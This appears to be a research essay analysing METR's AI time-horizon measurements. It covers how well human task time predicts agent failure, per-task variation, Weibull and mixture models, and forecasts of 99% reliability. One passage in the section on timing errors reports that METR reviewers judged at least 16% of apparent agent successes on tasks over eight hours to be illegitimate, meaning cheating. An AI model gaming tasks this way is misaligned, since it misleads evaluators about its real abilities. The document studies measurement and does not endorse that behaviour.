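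The main evidence that human time predicts agent failure comes from Kwa and colleagues, who averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and compared the averages with the logarithm of the task's human time. A straight line fits the data well, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in average success rate that the line accounts for) of 0.83 in the paper's chart and about 0.80 in its text.

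This fit looks better than it would to someone with a single task to hand over. Averaging over models and repeated runs removes much of the randomness in individual results. The tasks also range from one second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000, so even a crude measure of size would separate the easy end from the hard end. Suppose the line and the scatter around it stayed the same, but the tasks had only a quarter of the spread in log human time. The variation that the line accounts for shrinks with the square of the spread, so $R^2$ would fall to

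$$\frac{0.83/16}{0.83/16 + 0.17} \approx 0.23$$

### Tasks with the same human time

An agent's success rate can vary widely across tasks with the same human completion time. The five RE-Bench tasks in METR's current suite are all rated at eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so the half-life rule predicts a 32% chance of success on an eight-hour task. Its average over the five tasks was fairly close, at 40%, according to figures in METR's March note on modelling assumptions. But its success rates on the individual tasks were 0%, 25%, 25%, 50% and 100%.

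Claude Opus 4.6 then succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs on the four tasks that Opus 4.5 had not mastered, although its 12-hour horizon implies only 63%. When METR leaves out the 34 public tasks, including these five RE-Bench tasks, the horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven. METR attributes almost all of the drop to RE-Bench.

METR's results for GPT-5 show the same thing on more tasks. The model always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and always failed another third.

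This pattern would not appear if every human minute of a task carried the same independent risk of failure. GPT-5 would then have a 63% chance of succeeding on each run of a 90-minute task, the shortest in that group, and a 40% chance on each run of a three-hour task, the longest. Six runs of the same task would all end the same way at most 7% of the time, and eight runs even less often. In the actual results, all runs ended the same way on about two-thirds of the tasks.

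The tasks must therefore differ greatly in how risky they are for GPT-5. An agent has an even chance of succeeding six times in a row if its success rate is 89% per run, and an even chance of failing six times in a row if the rate is 11%. If two tasks of the same length have these success rates, the hazard per human minute is 19 times higher on the harder one. The hazard could still be constant within each attempt, but task length would be a poor predictor of the outcome near the horizon.

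Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen found a similar excess across all 228 tasks and 26 AIs. If runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right success rate for each task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. The expected share is much higher than 7% because most tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI.

Much of the difficulty that human time doesn't capture is shared across models. Kwa and colleagues report that task success is correlated between models, at about 0.73 on average, though some of this is due to task length. They also warn that a sample with unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon. But Fithian and Nguyen still had to allow for some models being unexpectedly good or bad at particular tasks, even after estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability.

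Agents also sometimes fail tasks that take people almost no time, and this distorts the fitted curve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better. Failures on very short tasks flatten the curve, which raises the success rates it predicts for very long tasks.

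### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen tested this by letting the data determine the shape of the relation. In place of the logarithm of human time $t$, they put a flexible curve $f$ that can bend but never goes down:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

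Here $p_j(t)$ is the chance that AI $j$ succeeds at a task of length $t$, and $\alpha_j$ is its ability. All 26 AIs share the same $\beta$ and the same $f$, so $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AIs in general. A second version of the model lets each task's difficulty lie above or below the curve, and lets related tasks be unusually easy or hard together.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. So moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

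On the fitted curve, two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult, which is hard to reconcile with human time as a count of equally risky steps. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute, an agent that succeeds at 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed at only 46% of 30-minute tasks, which are 15 times as long. The similar difficulty might be partly due to variation in the time people spend on instructions, or to the particular tasks that METR happened to include.

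A flexible curve can fit noise, so Fithian and Nguyen checked whether theirs predicts results that weren't used to fit it. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results on each group using models fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions on 12 measures, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Their baseline was a variant of METR's model that gives all AIs the same slope and that scored better than the original on 11 of the 12 measures. Both new models scored better than this baseline on all 12.

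Most of the improvement comes from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same. For most individual AIs, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the new curve comes from pooling them. The flat stretch therefore changes time horizon estimates more for older models than for current ones.

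Fithian and Nguyen also found that the abilities $\alpha_j$ from their second model, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons with an $R^2$ of 0.996. The horizons calculated from the same model match less well. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on its tasks than of the length of task an AI can do. The two measures would be equivalent if difficulty rose linearly with log human time.

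The line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where METR's tasks in that suite end. It could flatten again or become unusually steep for longer tasks, and a model that assumes a straight line would not show this.

### Kinds of work where human time predicts less

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, maths contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

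If the hazard is constant, a horizon 50 times shorter means 50 times as much risk per human minute. The agent may face more decisions per minute where it could make a mistake, or it may be more likely to make a mistake on each one. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that a higher chance of a mistake on each decision was a large part of the increase. METR doubted that clicking explained the poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a page's structure as text.

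The gap also describes agents as of March 2025. Computer-use horizons were roughly two years behind the others but growing about as fast. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 91.6% on a selection of 50 OSWorld tasks. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed that success falls with human time as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks. The comparison therefore shows that agents were much worse at computer use, but it doesn't test whether human time predicts which computer-use tasks they fail. On *OSWorld 2.0*, many tasks that were quick for people were hard for agents.

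Where METR had results for individual tasks or groups of tasks, it could measure how quickly a model's odds of failure rose with human time. It excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the human time multiplied those odds by less than 1.28. Below that threshold, METR considered the link between time and success too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful.

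In video understanding, success falls slowly as videos get longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its success would not fall below 50% until the videos were over 1,000 minutes long. METR suspects that the number of basic steps doesn't grow with the length of the video, since a question about a long video might depend on only a few moments. Video length is also a poor measure of human time, because a person can skip through a video.

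Human time can be strongly linked to failure even if the number of steps doesn't grow with it. LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, had one of the steepest slopes, but METR suspects that its hard problems are harder in ways other than being longer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's results well but not those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

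SWE-Lancer is more puzzling because its tasks resemble METR's. It contains about 1,400 freelance software jobs with the prices clients paid, which should reflect the hours of work. Yet o1's success rate did not correlate significantly with price. In January 2026, METR's note on the limits of time horizons still could not explain why. Prices also depend on what clients are willing to pay, so they may be a worse measure of human time than they seem.

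*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of results outside software. The study tested 41 language models on over 12,000 text-based work assignments drawn from a US government list of occupational tasks. Experienced workers estimated how long each assignment would take a person and judged whether a manager could use the model's answer without edits. Models succeeded 60% of the time, and the success rate was only 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks estimated to take people ten times as long.

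| | Effect of a tenfold increase in human time on the odds of failure | A success rate of 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, average slope | 7.3 times higher | 17% |
| METR's minimum slope for reporting a horizon | 2.3 times higher | 40% |
| Mertens and colleagues' work assignments | 1.3 times higher | 53% |

When Mertens and colleagues fitted their curve to METR's data, the slope was four times as steep as on their own work assignments. It was still less steep than METR's average, probably because their curve combines strong and weak models. But combining models doesn't explain the flat slope on the work assignments, since curves for individual models were not systematically steeper.

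Inaccurate human times could also flatten a slope. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. METR's study of its own estimates implies that they are typically wrong by about a factor of two.

Subject matter doesn't explain the difference either, because computing and mathematical jobs had almost the same slope as the full set. The form of the work is a more likely explanation. The models each wrote one answer of at most 700 words, with all the necessary information in the prompt, rather than acting as agents. A job that takes a person ten hours of reading and drafting might not give such a model many more chances to go wrong than a one-hour job. Mertens and colleagues suggest a possible derivation of their curve in which the slope depends on how many steps build on one another, though their findings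 don't rely on it.

When the slope is this flat, horizons can grow a lot without much change in what models can do. From mid-2024 to late 2025, the best models improved from 60% to 70% on tasks of about an hour and a half, which corresponds to the horizon doubling every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the change in success rates for this reason.

### Harder tasks that take people no longer

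Kwa and colleagues looked for other properties that make METR's tasks difficult. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, limits the agent's resources or has a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, each additional factor lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

If METR's curve has a slope of 1, one additional messiness factor, which lowers the success rate by eight percentage points, has the same effect on an agent at its 50% horizon as making the task about 1.4 times as long. Four additional factors would lower the success rate to 18%, the same as making the task 4.6 times as long. These comparisons assume that the factors' effects add up. As agents improved, however, their success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and less messy tasks.

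Messy tasks differ from tidy ones in many ways at once, so changing one thing about a task while keeping its goal the same is more informative. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, using 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. They ran each task on the normal site and on an altered one. An altered site might respond slowly, contain a misleading record or show a confirmation for a change it hadn't saved. A competent user could always detect the problem and work around it.

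The alterations lowered six agents' success rates by an average of 22.9 percentage points. People attempted 140 of the tasks, each twice in a row.

| | Normal site | Altered site |
|---|---|---|
| People's success rate, first attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% |
| People's median time, first attempt | 75.7 seconds | 82.0 seconds |
| People's success rate, second attempt | 80.7% | 75.0% |
| People's median time, second attempt | 32.3 seconds | 39.7 seconds |
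| Success rate of the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% |

The median time rose by 8% on the first attempt and 23% on the second. On a METR curve with a slope of 1, a 23% increase in human time would lower Gemini's success rate from 72% to 68%. For the rate to fall to 44.5%, the task would have to take people 3.2 times as long.

Some of the extra difficulty for people was that they failed more often, and METR's human times leave out failures. In its comparison of domains, METR allowed for human failures on OSWorld by dividing the human time by the success rate. Doing the same here gives increases in human time of 25% and 32%, still far too small to explain the agents' results. The comparison is approximate because the agents' figures cover all 519 tasks and METR's slope may not apply to websites.

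In one of these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the return, received a false confirmation and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Across the six agents, 70% of runs with this kind of false confirmation failed. Checking the order might take a person a few seconds, but an agent that doesn't check fails the task. The altered site therefore adds a decision that agents often get wrong without adding much human time.

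### Errors in the human times

Some of the scatter comes from errors in the human times. METR's March note estimates that 80% of individual baseliners' times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Combining several baseliners' times reduces the error. The geometric mean of two successful attempts should be within a factor of two of the true length about 80% of the time.

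Errors of this size can't explain much of the split in GPT-5's results. Even if researchers had estimated the length of every task near GPT-5's horizon, a task two-thirds of the way up a list sorted by true length would be about 2.5 times as long as one a third of the way up. That gap would have to be about 19-fold to separate a third of tasks that GPT-5 nearly always solves from a third that it nearly always fails.

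Experts estimated the length of 29% of the tasks in the current suite because METR had no usable baseline for them. Accuracy matters most for the longer tasks, and METR acknowledges in its January note that most of these have no baselines.

Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the human times too short. METR could instead treat a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, but it chose not to because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. In the 2025 study, baseliners failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks, those in HCAST and RE-Bench, so dividing the human times of those tasks by the success rate would nearly double them. The choice of average matters less. METR says that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%.

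Random errors can also bias the results for the strongest models. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, which inflates the horizons of agents that solve those tasks. When METR capped every task at eight hours to gauge the possible effect, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%.

METR then tried a method called SIMEX, in which it added more random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the estimate very uncertain and can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. The adjustment made little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

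Errors in human time estimates affect trends much less than individual horizons, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found. An error that changes every task's estimate by the same factor doesn't change doubling times, and even an error that grows with task length has a limited effect when the tasks span a wide range of lengths. METR's longest tasks take roughly 100,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of about 17 doublings. Overestimating the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest would add only one doubling to that range, or about 6%.

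The same mistake matters more over a shorter period. A horizon that grows from one hour to 12 hours doubles only 3.6 times, so one false doubling would be 28% of the apparent growth. METR also raises this problem in its January note, crediting Tom Cunningham with the point that systematic errors in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

The tasks in METR's November 2026 update are much longer, so its results depend even more on researchers' estimates. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baseliner timing in one appendix of the update, and diagnostics for time horizons in another. Better timing would not remove the scatter between tasks. In its March note, METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models", and lists this and the choice of tasks as the biggest sources of uncertainty.

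### Inferring human time from agents' failures

If human time predicts failure, it should also be possible to use how often models fail a task to estimate how long it takes people. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) proposes this to avoid timing people on every new benchmark.

They start with a standard model from item response theory, in which the chance that model $j$ succeeds at task $i$ is

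$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the task's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Liu and colleagues estimate all three from the models' successes and failures alone. They then fit a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. The line has an $R^2$ of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. For a task that nobody has timed, they calculate the difficulty from models' results and use the line to estimate the human time.

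Some of the method's predictions can be checked, so it isn't circular as a way of making predictions. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Liu and colleagues compared their estimates with the time the first successful human competitors took. The estimates were between half and twice the actual time for 92.3% of the tasks. The $R^2$ was only 0.45, but a few large errors or a narrow range of task lengths could make it low even if most estimates were close. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical estimate rose with the annotators' time categories, as it should.

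The Cybench test leaves out tasks that no model solved, because their difficulty can't be estimated reliably. These would include any task that people can do quickly but no model can do, which is the kind of task where the method should fail. If every model failed to close a moving pop-up that a person can close in two seconds, BRIDGE would estimate that the task takes people a very long time.

BRIDGE is less independent of METR's work when Liu and colleagues use it to measure progress. They find that horizons double about every six months and present this as independent support for METR's trend. Their results on other benchmarks are new evidence about how fast models are improving, but BRIDGE relies entirely on METR's human times to convert ability to hours. If those times were too high for long tasks, BRIDGE would reproduce the error. Liu and colleagues also partly justify their straight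 line with METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially, though the fit to METR's tasks supports the line without that argument.

Using BRIDGE's estimates to test whether human time predicts failure would be circular. BRIDGE gives a task a long estimated time if models often fail it, even if people could do the task in a minute.

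## What does the proxy do to forecasts of high reliability?

Some tasks are worth handing to an agent only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR gives the example of work where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. Nobody has measured the length of tasks agents can complete at that rate, so forecasters start from a 50% horizon and use a curve to estimate the horizon at higher success rates. The shape of that curve matters much more for these estimates than for a forecast of the 50% horizon.

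Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard implies they would be 3.1 times shorter. Later agents show a similar gap. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives figures for six newer models, taken from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant |
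|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6-fold | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5-fold | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0-fold | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3-fold | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4-fold | 114 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3-fold | 124 minutes |
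| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3-fold | 232 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 minutes | 5.6-fold | 336 minutes |

All eight gaps are wider than 3.1, though no single row is conclusive. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon starts at 5.3 hours. If the true value were 5.3 hours, a constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 102 minutes, well inside METR's interval for it of 27 to 170 minutes.

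The two horizons are also not independent measurements, because METR reads both from the same two-parameter curve. METR warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall if the model gets better at tasks it rarely completes, because the whole curve becomes flatter. Testing whether the hazard is constant requires fitting a different kind of curve to the underlying results.

### Hamilton's Weibull curve

Gus Hamilton did this in January 2026 with the Weibull curve, the next simplest model in survival analysis after a constant hazard:

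$$S(T) = e^{-(\lambda T)^k}$$

$\lambda$ sets the overall level of risk and $k$ sets how the risk changes with task length. If $k$ is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard per human minute falls as $T$ grows. At $k = 0.6$, it falls by about a quarter with each doubling of human time.

Hamilton used METR's results for frontier models and human baseliners, and found $k$ below 1 for all of them. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower $\lambda$ but no consistent difference in $k$, so progress seems to have reduced the hazard by a similar proportion at every task length.

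The gaps in the table give a rough check on these values. A Weibull curve with a gap of $G$ between its 50% and 80% horizons has $k = \ln 3.1/\ln G$. This gives a $k$ between 0.61 and 0.74 for six of the eight agents, 0.78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.49 for Opus 4.6. These results support the lower part of Hamilton's range, although the table's horizons come from METR's curve, not a Weibull fit.

*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) accepts Hamilton's conclusion because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord, since an extra parameter always lets a curve fit at least as well. I think the result for $k$ deserves less weight than Ord gives it, because the models all attempted the same tasks. A peculiarity of the suite that pushed $k$ down for one model would push it down for the rest too.

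Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's. Each curve fitted about half of the AI models better, and METR's had a slight edge overall. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data, but he says the data don't show which curve to use.

The low value for people, 0.37, might mean that they are better than agents at repairing their mistakes. Ord noted in 2025 that people succeeded on about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than a fifth of those that take 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give 6%. But METR's human results combine people of different abilities, which would make success fall more slowly with task length even if each person had a constant hazard. Failures unrelated to the task would also lower baseliners' success on short tasks as well as long ones. The value is therefore probably weak evidence about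 error correction.

### Three explanations for the same curve

The title of Ord's essay says that hazard rates decline as a task goes on. That is one interpretation of $k < 1$, but Zhao's proof shows that curves of this sort can't establish it. At least three other explanations would account for a similar curve.

Long tasks may contain fewer error-prone decisions per minute. Suppose that the number of decisions grows as a power $a$ of human time, so that $n = cT^a$, and that the error rate per decision is always $\varepsilon$. Then

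$$S(T) = (1-\varepsilon)^{cT^a} = e^{-\mu T^a}, \qquad \mu = -c\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

This is exactly a Weibull curve with $k = a$. The power of about 0.6 for steps in computer use came from different tasks and counted logged steps rather than decisions, so its similarity to Ord's summary value of 0.6 may not reflect a real connection.

The suite may also mix easy and hard tasks, which can make a constant hazard appear to fall, as Ord pointed out. The effect is larger when the tasks differ more. An agent with a half-life of 15 minutes on half of its tasks and four hours on the other half would succeed on 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted at one hour would predict 4% success on the four-hour tasks.

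Mixing can imitate a Weibull curve perfectly. For any $k$ below 1, there is a spread of hazard rates across tasks that gives exactly the same success rate at every length, with a constant hazard within each task. METR's curve can arise this way too. If hazard rates vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean $m$, the average success rate is

$$S(T) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda T}\,\frac{1}{m}e^{-\lambda/m}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+mT}$$

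which is METR's formula with a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of $1/m$.

GPT-5's results suggest that the differences between tasks are large enough to matter. METR found that, of the tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 completed a third every time, a third sometimes and a third never. Suppose its true success rates on these thirds are 97%, 50% and 3%, and the hazard is constant within each task. Its 50% horizon would then be 5.4 times as long as its 80% horizon, close to the ratio of 5.5 in METR's figures. The success rates are my guess, but they have to be roughly this extreme for most tasks in the first and last thirds to give the same result every time.

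Errors in the human times have a similar effect. A task recorded as taking an hour may take 20 minutes or three hours, so the tasks recorded at any one length are a mixture of true lengths. If every human time were as inaccurate as METR's researchers' estimates and the hazard were constant, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would be a factor of about 4.2 instead of 3.1. With errors typical of a single baseliner, it would be about 3.7. These errors could therefore explain a good part of the gap for o3 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the more common gaps of five or six.

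ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals around horizons by only 14%. This also suggests that random timing errors are a modest part of the problem, though it doesn't test the curve's shape. Cheating may flatten the curve further, because counting illegitimate successes would make agents look better on long tasks than they are. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

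In Jacob Hilton's model in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, the hardest subtask alone decides the outcome. This model produces METR's curve with a slope of 1 and without compounding. The calculation above derived the same curve from tasks where every minute adds risk. A good fit between success and human time therefore doesn't show that human time measures the number of steps.

### How to tell the explanations apart

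Settling this requires data other than more pass rates plotted against human time. One approach is to build the same task in several lengths, for example by having an agent stop halfway through a project in one version and finish it in another. If an agent completes the first half 80% of the time, a constant hazard implies that it completes the whole project 64% of the time. If decisions become sparser with $k = 0.6$, that figure should be about 71%. The agent would have to attempt each version many times, and somebody would have to check that the first half was as hard as the second.

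To test for mixing, researchers could group tasks by kind, or by how other models did on them, and fit a curve to each group. If mixing is responsible, $k$ should move towards 1 within the groups. Fithian and Nguyen found far more sets of repeated runs that all succeeded or all failed than METR's type of curve implies, which already shows that tasks of equal length differ a lot. Sparser decisions alone wouldn't produce this excess, because every task of the same length would still have the same success rate.

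To test whether timing errors lower $k$, researchers could have more people do the same tasks and see whether $k$ rises as the human times become more accurate. A cheaper test would be to add artificial noise to the existing times and measure how much $k$ falls.

It would also help to know where in a task agents make their fatal mistakes. If the hazard were constant, the median fatal mistake on a task that agents complete half the time would come about two-fifths of the way through. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a median of 18% in their failed runs, measured by position in the agent's log. This seems to support a falling hazard, but an agent that loops after its mistake makes the log longer, so the mistake appears earlier than it would on a scale of human minutes.

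Mixing currently has the best evidence, because the repeated runs show it directly and GPT-5's split is about large enough to explain its gap. Decisions may also be sparser on long tasks.

### What happens at 99%

On a Weibull curve, the horizon at success rate $p$ is

$$T_p = T_{50}\left(\frac{-\ln p}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/k}$$

The exponent $1/k$ makes a large difference at high success rates:

| Shape $k$ | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success at twice the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
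|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 0.32 | about 1/70 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | about 1/110 | 27% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | about 1/1,160 | 35% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.05 | about 1/93,000 | 41% | 31% |

Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% means limiting the agent to tasks a tenth as long if the hazard is constant, and about 1/46 as long if $k = 0.6$. But agents do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than a constant hazard would predict.

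Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the predicted 99% horizon is 35 minutes with a constant hazard and two minutes with $k = 0.6$. For a 160-hour task, the predicted success rate is 6% with a constant hazard and 20% with $k = 0.6$.

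The difference also affects forecasts of when agents will become reliable. The 99% horizon lags the 50% horizon by about six doublings with a constant hazard and about ten with $k = 0.6$. According to Metavert, METR currently estimates that the horizon doubles every 129 days, so the delay would be 2.2 or 3.6 years, respectively. Both figures assume that the doubling time and the shape of the curve stay the same.

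OpenAI's use of agents offers a check outside METR's suite. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of how often agents complete research tasks without human help. In October, the estimated rate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. Under the constant-hazard rule, doubling the task length squares the success rate, so the rule predicts only 21% for the longer tasks. In March, the estimated rates were 23% and 13%, and the rule predicts 5% for the longer tasks.

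The data from both months give a $k$ of about 0.45, even though success rates rose a lot between them. These tasks vary in difficulty. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code. Researchers may also hand over different kinds of work for long tasks than for short ones, so the comparison is less controlled than one on a fixed set of tasks.

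The same October figures show how much the curve's shape matters below the 50% horizon. Extending them downwards with a constant hazard gives an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes, while the curve that fits both bands gives about ten minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with an extrapolation of METR's chart, and its ratios imply an 80% horizon at OpenAI of about 12 minutes. This isn't independent confirmation, since Naam uses the same OpenAI report.

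Naam finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon for comparable models, and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes this mainly to real work being messier than benchmarks. That may well be right, since both figures in each ratio are 80% horizons, so an error in converting 50% horizons to 80% horizons would not by itself explain the gap.

### The cause of the curve matters too

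The 1/1,160 figure applies only if the Weibull curve holds for tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. Other curves can match it at 50% and 80% but differ considerably at 99%, as the table shows for GPT-5. The three kinds of task in the second row are the hypothetical thirds described above, with success rates of 97%, 50% and 3% at the 50% horizon.

| Model of GPT-5's failures | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at twice the 50% horizon |
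|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, the same for every task | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 25% |
| Constant hazard, three kinds of task | 25 minutes | 59 seconds | 40% |
| METR's curve | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 36% |
| Weibull curve | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 33% |

The last three models have almost the same 80% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of four. Ord reports a much larger difference, with the Weibull's 99% horizon a twentieth of the one from METR's curve. The table's curves differ less because I chose them to share 50% and 80% horizons.

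If mixing is the cause, a user who can recognise the easiest tasks in advance may be able to safely hand over tasks much longer than any of these figures. In the three-kinds model, GPT-5 would have a 99% horizon of about 45 minutes on the easiest third of tasks, compared with 59 seconds overall. If the cause is instead that long tasks have fewer decisions per minute, sorting tasks wouldn't help, because all tasks of the same length would be equally risky.

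### Why METR doesn't publish 99% horizons

METR says it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon, but its whole suite has 228. The number 300 makes sense statistically because an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time. Even a perfect record would therefore only just show that its failure rate was below 1%. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set could miss whatever would make the agent fail in actual use.

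The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes it harder to measure how long humans take to do them. If an agent passed each of METR's 66 software atomic actions once, that would show only that its failure rate on such tasks was probably below about 4.4%.

Faulty tasks also make high reliability hard to measure. If 2% of tasks at every length were broken or unfair, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every agent's 99% horizon as zero. A 99% horizon is meaningful only if far fewer than 1% of tasks are faulty. The same faults would hardly affect the 50% horizon.

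A more flexible curve would help with the 80% horizon but not much with the 99% one. METR would prefer such a curve, but says it has too few tasks to fit many more parameters for each agent. Fithian and Nguyen's curve avoids this problem because all the agents share it, but it is flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If an agent's success rate is close to 80% throughout that range, a small change in its results could move its 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 2.

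METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons. Hamilton's finding that $k$ doesn't change much between models also suggests this. But METR gets the 50% and 80% horizons from one curve, so their similar growth mostly shows that the curve's slope has been stable. This similarity is weak evidence about failures at the 1% level, which may come from rare kinds of task that the suite doesn't contain.

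## Does a longer time horizon mean fewer errors per step?

One might infer from a doubling of time horizons that agents' error rates have halved, as Ord did for the hazard rate. Sinha and colleagues calculated how accurate each step would have to be for METR's trend to continue. Their calculation also suggests that equal gains in accuracy lengthen tasks by more as accuracy rises. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 90.5% lengthens the task that a model can complete half the time from 6.6 steps to 6.9, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length.

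Part of this acceleration comes from measuring accuracy in percentage points. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the time horizon, whatever the starting rate. Progress speeds up only if developers can halve the error rate more and more quickly, and the formula gives no reason to expect that.

### What a doubling can consist of

Suppose that the number of error-prone decisions grows as a power of human time, so that a task of $T$ minutes contains $cT^a$ of them. If each has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of going wrong and sinking the attempt, the 50% horizon is

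$$T_{50} \approx \left(\frac{\ln 2}{c\,\varepsilon}\right)^{1/a}$$

Halving the error rate therefore multiplies the horizon by $2^{1/a}$. The last column of the table applies this formula to an 11-fold increase in horizon, from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 to 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Exponent $a$ | Decisions per minute on longer tasks | Effect of halving the error rate on the horizon | Fall in $c\varepsilon$ needed for an 11-fold increase |
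|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Fewer | 3.2 times longer | 4.3-fold |
| 1 | The same | 2 times longer | 11-fold |
| 1.5 | More | 1.6 times longer | 38-fold |

The horizon depends only on the product of $c$ and $\varepsilon$, so halving either one has the same effect, and horizon data can't show which one changed. With $a = 1$, the 11-fold increase could mean that agents make one-eleventh as many errors per decision, that they are as error-prone as before but face one-eleventh as many decisions, or that both numbers fell by a factor of 3.4.

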